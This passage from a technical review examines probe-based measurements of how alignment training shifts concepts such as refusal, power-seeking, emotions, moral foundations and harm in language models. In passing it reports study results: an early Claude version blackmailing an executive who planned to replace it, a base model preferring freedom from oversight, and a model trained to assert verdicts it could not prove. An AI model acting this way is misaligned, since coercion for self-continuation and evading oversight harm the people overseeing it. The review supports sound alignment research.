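Pooling different training methods can also produce a correlation. Suppose half of the checkpoints come from reinforcement learning and cluster near zero change, while the other half come from supervised fine-tuning and cluster four standard deviations away on both measures. Within each cluster, internal and behavioural change are unrelated. The correlation over all checkpoints is still 0.8, about the value reported for refusal. It would show that supervised fine-tuning changes both the distances and the behaviour, but not that the size of one change predicts the size of the other. Calculating the correlation separately for each method would help settle this.

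The negative correlations for power-seeking and sycophancy raise a separate problem. If positive scores mean better alignment throughout, refusal behaviour worsened as its two averages moved closer together, while behaviour on power-seeking and sycophancy improved as theirs did. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the directions for these two concepts may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural metric has the opposite sign. The first suggestion cannot explain a negative correlation with distance, because swapping the positive and negative examples reverses the direction without changing the distance between their averages.

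The second suggestion is possible, because the table of benchmarks lists a lower rate of accepting modification as preferred for corrigibility, although the study defines corrigibility as accepting modification. If the scores follow that table, the correlation of 0.65 has the wrong sign too. Whatever the cause, someone who knew only that the separation for an eighth concept had shrunk could not tell whether behaviour had improved or worsened.

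The finding that reinforcement learning preserved the directions is also weaker than the corresponding finding for behaviour. Elcock and colleagues set no equivalence margin for the separation ratio, so "preserved" means only that the ratios look close to 1. The ratio also does not show whether the directions rotated. Putting a bound on the change would require a margin set in advance (such as 0.95 to 1.05), several training runs for each condition, and a measure of direction alongside the ratio.

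*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why several runs are needed. Kaplan fine-tuned models on medical advice and used Nghiem and colleagues' code to read seven traits from their activations. On some traits, two runs that differed only in their random seed gave readings about 20% of the full effect apart, while choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. These figures do not carry over to separation ratios, because Kaplan measured positions along fixed directions. However, intervals for separation ratios may also be much too narrow if they reflect only the choice of test examples.

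In Elcock and colleagues' own results, behaviour on some dimensions, such as sycophancy, worsened early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the activations moved steadily further from those of the starting model. How closely internal change follows behaviour therefore depends on which internal change the researcher measures.

### The eight dimensions without a probe

Elcock and colleagues have evidence about behaviour but no direct evidence about how the models represent the concept for eight of the fifteen behaviours: jailbreak robustness, truthfulness, hallucination, belief consistency, toxicity, survival instinct, myopic reward and instruction following. It would be wrong to list any of these as internally unchanged.

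Reinforcement learning clearly shifted three behaviours, all in Llama-3.1-8B. The model became better at refusing jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also answered more questions it should have declined, which greatly raised its hallucination rate. Of the three behaviours, only stereotype has a concept direction, so the internal results do not cover the improvement in jailbreak refusal or the rise in hallucination, which was the only harmful change.

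Other work suggests the hallucination result extends beyond one model. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks could reduce refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the appropriate refusal.

Still, a change in behaviour doesn't establish a change in the representation of the concept. Laubrock took otherwise identical fine-tuning data and added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook material and reversed them on chat messages, while probe results on the texts themselves changed little. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic problems and rewarded it for one verdict even when it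 could not prove that verdict. Under unfavourable payoffs, the model learned to give this verdict almost every time, yet a probe fitted before the training still read the correct answer from its activations. They also cite experiments in which supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", although probes could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

Llama-3.1-8B may still recognise questions it cannot answer but no longer act on that recognition, or it may have lost the ability to recognise them. The behavioural results fit both explanations. The difference matters for repair, because a model that still recognises such questions may only need to relearn how to respond to them.

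Stable behaviour is also a poor guide to what happened internally. Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in the medical training data and tested whether the models declined options that would expand their own resources or access. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 75% harmful data and reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer only 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. Kaplan put an upper bound of 3 points on that difference. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points, and the power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to the reading of a model trained entirely on harmful advice.

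Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so they agree with behaviour under that condition. The experiment shows that a tight bound in one setting does not rule out a large change in another. However, the readings did not isolate power-seeking. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making behaviour less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content. Elcock and colleagues probed no control concepts, so they can't tell how much of the compression they found was specific to alignment.

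Results for a probed concept also cannot substitute for results for a related concept that was not probed. Jailbreak robustness seems close to refusal, yet reinforcement learning shifted jailbreak robustness in Llama-3.1-8B but not refusal. Survival instinct belongs to the same domain as power-seeking and coordination, but those two responded differently to supervised fine-tuning, which compressed power-seeking and left coordination comparatively stable. Sycophancy is a poor substitute for truthfulness, since factual truth probes transfer weakly to sycophantic lies. The honesty results in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* suggest that truthfulness might even move in the opposite direction from refusal.

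### Using behaviour to choose what to probe

Elcock and colleagues call the seven concepts a selection but give no reason for their choice. Missing data cannot explain most of the omissions. Panickssery and colleagues had already built contrasting examples of hallucination, myopic reward and survival instinct in 2023, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses contrasting prompts for the same three concepts. TruthfulQA, a benchmark Elcock and colleagues used to test behaviour, could have supplied examples for truthfulness. In *Linear Separability*, probes fitted on TruthfulQA also worked on exam questions from another benchmark, with AUROCs above 0.99 in four of five fine-tuned models.

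ToxiGen, the study's toxicity benchmark, already contains benign and toxic statements. For jailbreak robustness, a researcher could compare jailbreak prompts that the model refuses with ones it answers. Instruction following is harder to define, but it does not pose the problem that it did for Du and colleagues' base models, because the starting models in this study already followed instructions. The case for omitting belief consistency is strongest, because it is a relation between several answers. No single text shows it, so a probe on one activation may be unsuitable.

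A selection based on behaviour would have put hallucination and jailbreak robustness near the top, and would have included indeterminate dimensions, where a large change remains possible. This approach is sensible because each probe takes effort, and an observed change is a good reason to look for its cause. But it misses internal changes that have no visible effect. In Kaplan's experiment, a selection based on answers with reasoning switched on would have left nothing to probe at any dose up to 75%. Researchers should therefore screen behaviour in the settings in which people will use the model, and also probe some dimensions whose behaviour did not change.

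Kaplan's procedure is a good precedent in two respects. Kaplan tested seven behavioural dimensions in a preliminary run and chose the two with the clearest shifts, self-interest and acceptance of oversight. Effects chosen for their size tend to look larger than they are, so Kaplan then wrote new questions for both dimensions. The shift in self-interest after fully harmful training fell from about 18 points in the preliminary run to 12 on the new questions. Kaplan also measured all seven of Nghiem and colleagues' traits internally, including those with no matching behavioural test, so the choice of behaviours did not limit the internal measurements.

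Researchers may need to choose concepts separately for each model. Nghiem and colleagues used honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence to predict when fine-tuning would make four models misaligned. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone led to the same decisions as all seven on their test data. But when they searched for the three traits that best ranked each model's checkpoints, no trait appeared in all four sets.

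## 171 emotion concepts in Claude and Gemma

Elcock and colleagues had no probe for eight of their fifteen behaviours. Two other studies from 2026 covered a single domain, emotion, much more thoroughly, with probes for 171 concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, before and after post-training. Six months later, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to six versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

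The emotion directions in Claude are relevant to alignment because they affect its behavior. In one set of test scenarios, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with the direction for "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering with the one for "calm" reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

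### Building the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. That makes 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If mᵢ is the average activation for the 1,200 stories about emotion i, and M is the average over all 171 emotions, the vector for that emotion is

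vᵢ = mᵢ − M.

The vector for sadness therefore points from the average emotion towards sadness, whereas a contrast with neutral text would have given a different direction. Because the average is subtracted, the 171 vectors sum to zero. For any activation x, the 171 dot products vᵢ · x also sum to zero, so some can rise only if others fall. Sofroniew and colleagues reported cosines, which also divide by each vector's length, so their readings need not sum to exactly zero. Even so, the changes they published average about +0.001, while the average absolute change is about 0.013. The full set can show that gloom became more active relative to other emotions, but not whether emotion in general became more or less active.

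The vectors also responded to some content unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components to explain half of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. Their qualitative findings also held without this step.

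With the emotion words banned, the stories still contain the vocabulary that usually accompanies them. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much this vocabulary could explain by averaging static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, over each story. This method ignores word order and uses no language model. On stories that another researcher had generated with the same prompt, the averages separated each of twelve emotions from the rest with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A probe fitted on such stories could therefore be largely detecting emotional vocabulary.

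Barenholtz acknowledges that two of Sofroniew and colleagues' results go beyond this explanation. These are the steering and a test in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" reading rose too, although almost every word in the prompt stayed the same.

### Claude before and after post-training

To compare the model before and after post-training, Sofroniew and colleagues probed both versions with the same vectors, taken from the post-trained model. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Readings there predicted the reply's emotional tone better than readings at the end of the user's message (a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59). Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally challenging, such as extravagant praise or a question about how the model feels about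 Anthropic withdrawing it.

The 171 readings for one version of the model form its profile. The profiles before and after post-training had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The researchers also subtracted the base reading from the post-trained reading for each emotion to get 171 shifts. The shifts on neutral prompts had a correlation of 0.90 with those on challenging prompts, so post-training changed the readings in much the same way on both kinds of prompt.

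These are the largest changes in each direction, averaged over all prompts, along with those for the two emotions in the blackmail experiment:

| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
| Reflective | −0.0038 | 0.0261 | +0.0299 |
| Vulnerable | 0.0094 | 0.0382 | +0.0288 |
| Calm | 0.0068 | 0.0108 | +0.0040 |
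| Desperate | −0.0072 | −0.0129 | −0.0056 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| Exuberant | 0.0088 | −0.0189 | −0.0277 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

The replies changed in a similar direction. When told it was basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

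Sofroniew and colleagues summarise the pattern as a move towards lower valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and lower arousal (how intense or energetic it is). The full list of 171 changes, which they published so readers can check, fits this summary only partly. Readings rose by about 0.02 for "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful", which are pleasant emotions, and by 0.012 to 0.014 for "anxious", "stressed" and "tense", which are not low in arousal. The researchers' other description, that introspective emotions rose and outwardly expressive ones fell, fits better.

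The correlation of 0.90 may have a simpler cause than a change in emotion. Suppose post-training adds the same vector δ to the activation at the colon on every prompt. The dot product with each emotion vector vᵢ then changes by vᵢ · δ, so the shifts on neutral and challenging prompts match perfectly, even if δ represents something other than emotion. A general change at that token is plausible because post-training teaches the model to begin acting as the assistant there. Laubrock likewise found much larger changes where the answer forms than over the text before it. The neutral prompts control for what the user wrote, but the study has no non-emotion concepts as controls, so it cannot show whether emotion concepts changed more than unrelated ones.

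### The assumption that the vectors keep their meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues say they did not measure whether post-training changed the directions of the emotion vectors. They assume the vectors keep their meaning and attribute the shifts mainly to changes in how the network connects concepts. If that assumption is wrong, some of the shifts could come from rotation of the vectors.

The best support for the assumption comes from an experiment on preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity a preference score. In the post-trained model, emotions that read higher on preferred activities, such as "blissful", also made activities more attractive when the researchers steered with them. The correlation between an emotion's link to preference and its steering effect was 0.85 in the post-trained model and 0.87 in the base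 model, using the same vectors. The vectors as a group therefore still work in the base model, which they were not fitted on. But preference depends heavily on whether an emotion is pleasant, so this is much better evidence that the vectors capture valence than that they distinguish, say, "brooding" from "weary".

Anthropic's summary states the conclusion more firmly, describing the vectors as inherited from pretraining and their activation as shaped by post-training. The claim about activation follows from the measurements if the vectors kept their meaning, but the claim about inheritance is an inference because the comparison did not include vectors fitted separately on the base model.

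Research on other models makes inheritance from pretraining plausible. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories generated by Claude. The first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, but only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two other open models, both already instruction-tuned.

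### Effect-size floors in the Gemma study

The October study covers Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Hollowell fitted new vectors on every version and compared how they are arranged relative to one another. The comparison includes how much of the variation among the vectors each of the first two principal components explains, and how closely these components follow human ratings of valence and arousal. Those ratings exist for 45 of the 171 emotions.

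Hollowell preregistered the study in July 2026, fixing the measures, the predictions and, for most measures, an effect-size floor (the smallest change that would count as an effect). Only the results for the 27B base model existed by then, so the new data could not influence the floors.

The floor for correlations, 0.15, comes from their expected error. Under Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r), a correlation based on n items has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the difference between two independent correlations, each based on 45 emotions, the standard error is √(2/42) ≈ 0.22. Near r = 0.6, this is about 0.14 on the original correlation scale, which Hollowell rounded up to 0.15. The floor for variance shares, 1 percentage point, comes from a discrepancy of that size between a caption and a figure in Sofroniew and colleagues' paper.

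The main results for tuning, with each change calculated as tuned minus base, were:

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Floor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component's correlation with valence | +0.054 | +0.062 | +0.052 | +0.056 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Second component's correlation with arousal | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.089 | −0.083 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Second component's share of variance, in points | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
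| Third component's share of variance, in points | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1.0 | 0.0013 |
| Stability of the arrangement across later layers | +0.0002 | −0.00001 | +0.042 | +0.014 | 0.01 | None |

Hollowell predicted that tuning would raise both correlations, but the correlation with arousal fell at every model size. Both average changes are below the floor, and neither is significant in the preregistered test.

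The second component's average share of variance fell by 0.32 points, from 13.4% to 13.0% (rounded). With 205,200 stories, resampling typically moves a share by only 0.06 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be a sampling accident. It still counts as null because it is less than a third of the floor. The p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs, since there is only one tuned model of each size.

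The last row is the only one above its floor, and its result depends on a single layer. In the 27B base model, the emotions are arranged very differently in the final layer than in other late layers. When Hollowell left out that layer, the effect of tuning disappeared.

### Below a floor is not the same as absent

Hollowell cautions that these verdicts are for differences below a floor, "not differences shown to be absent". The caution is justified because the rule compares only the estimate with the floor, while a bounded absence requires the whole interval to lie within the margin. For arousal, the preregistered test implies a 90% interval of very roughly −0.23 to 0.07, which includes both zero and changes well beyond the floor, so the result would be inconclusive.

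The floor is also too high because Hollowell's calculation treats the correlations before and after tuning as independent, even though both use the same 45 emotions. An emotion with an unusual human rating affects both correlations in a similar way, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In an analysis that was not preregistered, Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions and recalculated both correlations on each sample. The 95% intervals for the change in correlation were 0.030 to 0.091 for valence and −0.129 to −0.045 for arousal, and neither includes zero.

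Both narrower intervals lie within ±0.15. With 0.15 as an equivalence margin, they would show that the changes are real but smaller than the margin. That would be weak reassurance, because the margin comes from an overestimate of the error. By Hollowell's calculation, floors based on the correct errors would be six to fifteen times lower, or about 0.01 to 0.025, and both changes would be above them. Researchers who set a floor in advance can't adjust it to suit the results, but they can still choose it badly.

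The Gemma study also includes no steering and no behavioural tests, so it can't show whether a fall of 0.083 is trivial.

The choice of layer can matter more than tuning. Hollowell read each model two-thirds of the way through its layers, which for the 2B model falls between layers 17 and 18. The base version's correlation with arousal was 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. The difference, 0.157, is larger than the floor and nearly twice the average change from tuning.

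The measures in the table would also miss a rotation of all 171 vectors together, since it would leave their arrangement unchanged. These measures therefore do not test Sofroniew and colleagues' assumption that the directions stay fixed. Hollowell has published the vectors for every version, and the base and tuned models of each size share the same coordinates, so researchers could compute the cosine between each emotion's directions before and after tuning.

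### Raw and centred readings

Hollowell also made a fixed-probe comparison similar to the one on Claude. For each model size, he used the tuned model's uncleaned vectors to read both the base and tuned versions on the same 500 neutral dialogues. He then correlated the two versions' profiles, once using raw readings and once using centred readings, for which he first subtracted each version's own average activation over the dialogues.

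| Model size | Correlation of raw profiles | Correlation of centred profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.9967 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 0.9993 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.9987 | 0.954 |

A researcher would conclude that tuning barely changed the readings at any model size if they saw only the raw profiles, but that it erased the 9B model's profile if they saw only the centred ones.

The raw correlations are high because activations for different texts have a large component in common. This component contributes a fixed amount to each emotion's reading, and that amount can dominate the comparison. In the following invented example with three emotions, the common component contributes the same amounts before and after training, but the remainder reverses completely:

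| | Emotion A | Emotion B | Emotion C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the common component | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Remainder before training | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Remainder after training | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Full reading before training | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Full reading after training | 0.29 | −0.09 | −0.20 |

The full readings have a correlation of 0.999 and the remainders have a correlation of −1.

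Centring creates a separate problem because it makes a model's activations average exactly zero over the dialogues, so their average dot product with any vector is also zero. The centred profile is nonzero only because a cosine first scales each dialogue's activation to length one. For example, the values −3, 1, 1 and 1 average 0, but scaling each to size one gives −1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The profile therefore reflects how unevenly the dialogues are spread around their average, which has no obvious connection to how active an emotion is.

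This makes the correlation of −0.121 less alarming. It isn't noise, because profiles from two halves of the dialogues correlated at 0.975 in the base version and 0.983 in the tuned one. But it comes from very few of the 9B model's 3,584 coordinates. The correlation rises to 0.77 without the coordinate that varies most across dialogues, to 0.92 without the top two, and to 0.96 without 21. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that tuning scrambled the model's emotion readings.

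In research on alignment training, centring each version separately has the further disadvantage of removing any shift common to all texts, as the fitted maps that repair fixed probes also do. If Sofroniew and colleagues had centred their readings this way, they would have removed much of the change they found, because it was so similar across prompts. Reporting the shift itself is more informative, along with a check on whether the probe still ranks individual texts in the same order. A researcher could check this by correlating each emotion's readings on the 500 dialogues before and after tuning, without averaging them first.

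Hollowell calculated the shifts, and they varied between Gemma models. The shifts at 2B and 9B correlated at 0.54, but those at 27B had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.17 with those at the smaller sizes. The correlations with Claude's shifts were −0.24 at 2B, 0.23 at 9B and 0.03 at 27B. "Spiteful" had the largest fall in Claude but the fourth-largest rise in the 2B model. The two studies used different prompts and tokens, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, there is no good evidence that post-training generally makes models more brooding or less playful.

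### What a long list can and cannot reveal

The long list revealed changes few researchers would have thought to look for. Someone choosing emotions for their effect on misconduct would probably have picked "desperate" and "calm", whose readings changed by only −0.006 and +0.004. "Brooding" changed seven times as much as "desperate". Without the other emotions for comparison, it would also have been hard to tell whether a cosine change of 0.006 is large. However, the largest of the 171 estimated changes are likely to be somewhat too large, and the published list for Claude gives no uncertainty intervals.

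A long list also lets researchers rank concepts and test whether the ranking holds elsewhere. Hollowell lined up the first two components of each base model with those of its tuned version and measured how far each emotion had moved. The rankings at 2B and 27B correlated at 0.81. At every size, "regretful" was among the five emotions that moved furthest, and "guilty" was among the top six. This suggests that tuning particularly affects self-conscious moral emotions. Hollowell tested this and detected no effect, but the test included only seven such emotions, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

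The readings for "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" had fallen sharply at 27B, so Hollowell predicted that they would also fall on twelve new scenarios. All three did, with a combined p-value of 0.056. He had not set a threshold in advance, and chose 0.05 after seeing this result, so he counted the prediction as unconfirmed. Rankings like these are useful for finding hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs a test on new data with a threshold set in advance.

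The 171 probes provide much less than 171 independent pieces of evidence, because many emotions have similar vectors. One way to count the effective number of dimensions is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This equals 1 if a single component holds all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. In the six Gemma models it was between 6.9 and 8.4, so another synonym for "sad" adds very little.

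Testing many emotions also doesn't reduce the chance of missing a change in honesty, refusal or deception, none of which is on the list. Of the 40 relevant concepts in the earlier example, a list like this might thoroughly cover one or two. In Claude, "defiant" fell by 0.016 and "obstinate" by 0.025, but these drops may not mean that the model accepts correction more readily. The vectors come from stories about people in everyday situations, and nobody has shown that they measure a model's attitude to oversight.

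Sofroniew and colleagues' preference data show how much such a list can miss. One of the 64 activities was being free from human oversight and monitoring. The base model preferred it to proofreading text, with scores of 1,619 and 1,574. After post-training, freedom from oversight scored 620 and proofreading scored 1,679. Despite this large change in a preference that matters for alignment, the "hostile" reading for freedom from oversight fell only from 0.012 to 0.011. The "blissful" reading fell by 0.006, but it also fell by 0.004 for proofreading. The researchers published readings on these activities for only those two emotions, so others may have changed more. Finding out whether post-training changed how Claude represents oversight would require a probe for oversight.

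## Moral and harm concepts and the problem of general drift

Even a well-built probe for the right concept can mislead researchers about what training did. Training can rotate most directions at once, as distillation did in Tsatsos's experiments, so a rotation of the honesty direction may have little to do with honesty. The readings of 171 emotion concepts in Claude left a similar doubt about whether the changes were specific to emotions, because the list included no other kind of concept. The same question applies to moral concepts, where any change is easy to attribute to alignment training.

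### Five moral foundations in seven pairs of models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. The study covers five: Care (preventing suffering), Fairness, Loyalty to one's group, Authority (respect for legitimate leaders and traditions) and Sanctity (purity as opposed to degradation). The theory groups Care with Fairness because both protect individuals, and the other three together because they hold communities together.

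The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models: Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B. They expanded a published set of one-sentence scenarios to about 200 per moral foundation. In one Care scenario, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Another set describes breaches of social convention. For each version of each model, they computed a foundation's direction as the difference of means between its scenarios and the social convention scenarios.

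Yu and colleagues then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They measured how far the readings for moral posts lay from those for non-moral posts with a standardised Wasserstein distance,

W̃ = W₁ ÷ σ,

where W₁ is the average distance that one group's readings would have to move to match the other group's distribution, and σ is the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, W̃ is the gap between their averages in standard deviations.

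At the best layer for each foundation, the base models had values from 0.16 to 0.71, which correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.69. The foundations were therefore readable before post-training, but only weakly. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the moral structure and post-training selectively rewires it.

The changes differed between model families. Separation rose by 0.35 for Care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for Sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama-3.1-70B it changed by no more than 0.14 for any foundation. These comparisons use the layer where the base model did best, which favours the base model because the highest score across layers is partly due to chance. This choice may account for some of the decline in Qwen, but it tends to understate the increases in Llama and Mistral.

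Post-training made direction reversals much rarer in the Llama-3.1 models. A reversal occurs at a layer if posts about a foundation have a lower median reading on its direction than non-moral posts do. The moral scenarios score higher by construction, so a reversal means that the direction points the wrong way for Reddit posts. The share of layers with a reversal, averaged over the five foundations, fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in Llama-3.1-70B. The other families changed much less.

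Across 32 layers and five foundations, the 8B figures amount to about 53 reversals in 160 comparisons before post-training and 6 afterwards. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the comparisons provide far fewer than 160 independent results. The count also ignores the size of each difference. If two medians are almost equal, a tiny shift can create or remove a reversal, and in the 8B base model the separation for Loyalty stayed close to zero throughout the late layers.

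Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to Llama's training pipeline, which they say made moral polarity consistent across layers. But the published reversal rates cover only moral foundations. Post-training may have made any direction fitted on short scenarios work better on Reddit posts, even one for past tense or formal style. The conventional scenarios cannot rule this out because they form one end of every direction. Comparing the foundations provides a partial check. A general change would produce a decline in all five, as in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas a large rise in Care alone would be easier to attribute to the concept.

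The effects of steering showed a similar split between model families. After post-training, the effect of a given amount of steering on answers to a moral questionnaire rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but fell by a factor of about two to four in the Qwen models. The directions therefore influence answers, but the increases might occur because tuned models respond more strongly to steering of any kind.

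### Seven kinds of harm across OLMo's training

Maruyama and Pace tracked harm concepts through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from random initial weights to the final instruction-tuned model. They released their code and directions, but their work is an exploratory forum post that the site's automated screening rejected, so it deserves more caution than a full paper.

They used seven categories from a dataset of harmful prompts: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction runs from the average activation of one fixed set of harmless prompts to the average for a category, at layer 15. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, AUROC was about 0.9 or higher even near initialisation, when the model could not yet represent harm. Tests on less similar data reduced the early scores:

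| Test data | AUROC near initialisation |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same datasets | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts rewritten with different vocabulary | About 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same sentence structure | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

Scores on the rewritten prompts then rose as training progressed. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, scores were again high early in training, probably because the rewriting had introduced a difference in style. A study that used only the first test would have found almost no change in harm concepts throughout training.

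The seven directions never merged into one. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed close together, while privacy stayed furthest away. Much of this arrangement already existed at initialisation, which suggests that shared wording explains part of it. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to a general harm direction, which was the clearest sign that particular concepts had changed.

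Otherwise, the categories' directions rotated in nearly the same pattern, with an especially large turn between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. The average activations for all the harmful categories and for the harmless prompts also moved sharply at the same checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the change came mostly from general shifts in the representation and less from learning about particular harms.

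Agreement among the seven categories only weakly supports that conclusion, because a change in how the model represents harm in general would also move them all. The movement of the harmless prompts is better evidence, but it shows only that activations moved, not that directions for unrelated concepts rotated as much. The researchers also fit a truthfulness probe, whose AUROC started much lower and rose gradually, but that comparison uses a different dataset and is weak evidence about rotation. Measuring how far the truthfulness direction rotated between the base model and supervised fine-tuning would be more informative.

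### When concepts share a comparison set

Part of the similarity between the harm directions comes from how the researchers built them. Let hᵢ be the average activation for category i and s the average for the harmless prompts, so that dᵢ = hᵢ − s. Suppose that h₁, h₂ and s have nothing in common, meaning that they have equal length ℓ and lie at right angles when measured from the overall average activation. Then

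d₁ · d₂ = ℓ², and each direction has length √2 ℓ,

so the cosine is ℓ² ÷ 2ℓ² = 0.5. Two unrelated concepts look moderately similar only because both contrasts subtract the same s.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured this effect in a small OLMo base model. Six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine of 0.013 when each had its own matched comparison sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared one neutral set. Six moral foundations with matched comparisons averaged 0.26, so they share something beyond a generic contrast with neutral text. All six non-moral probes reached perfect accuracy at their best layer, so probe failure doesn't explain their low cosines. Reblitz-Richardson notes that what the moral foundations share could still be emotional charge. Sentiment was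 only one of the six controls, and testing this explanation would require a matched set of emotionally charged but non-moral concepts.

The effect may also help explain an apparent contradiction about harm. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) fitted probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that, in all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined variation. If the probes' weights have similar lengths, this implies an average cosine of about 0.95. All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, which would not produce so high a figure alone. But the harmful prompts also came from a single benchmark, so the probes could have separated the two datasets by style. Shah and colleagues also found that new probes still worked after they removed each probe's direction, which is further evidence against reducing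 harm to one direction.

Using the same harmless prompts for all seven categories makes their directions appear to change together between the before and after measurements. The change in each direction is the change in the category's representation (hᵢ) minus the change in the harmless prompts' representation (s), so any change in s affects all seven results. Giving each category its own matched harmless prompts would remove this shared source of change.

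### Random directions and control concepts

A simple measure of general drift is one minus the average cosine similarity between the two model versions' activations on the same texts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* reports this measure alongside the stability of its concept directions. But activations share a large common component, so the measure can be small even when many concept directions rotate. It also gives no range against which to judge the change in a single concept.

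Random directions are a better baseline, but an easy one to beat. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) took the main directions in which alignment training had changed models' weights. They then fine-tuned the aligned models and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions. Compared with random directions, the alignment directions preserved more of the harmful behaviour from harmful training data, but also more of the improvement from training on mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions reflect learning in general. Without the mathematics task as a control, these directions would have looked specific to safety.

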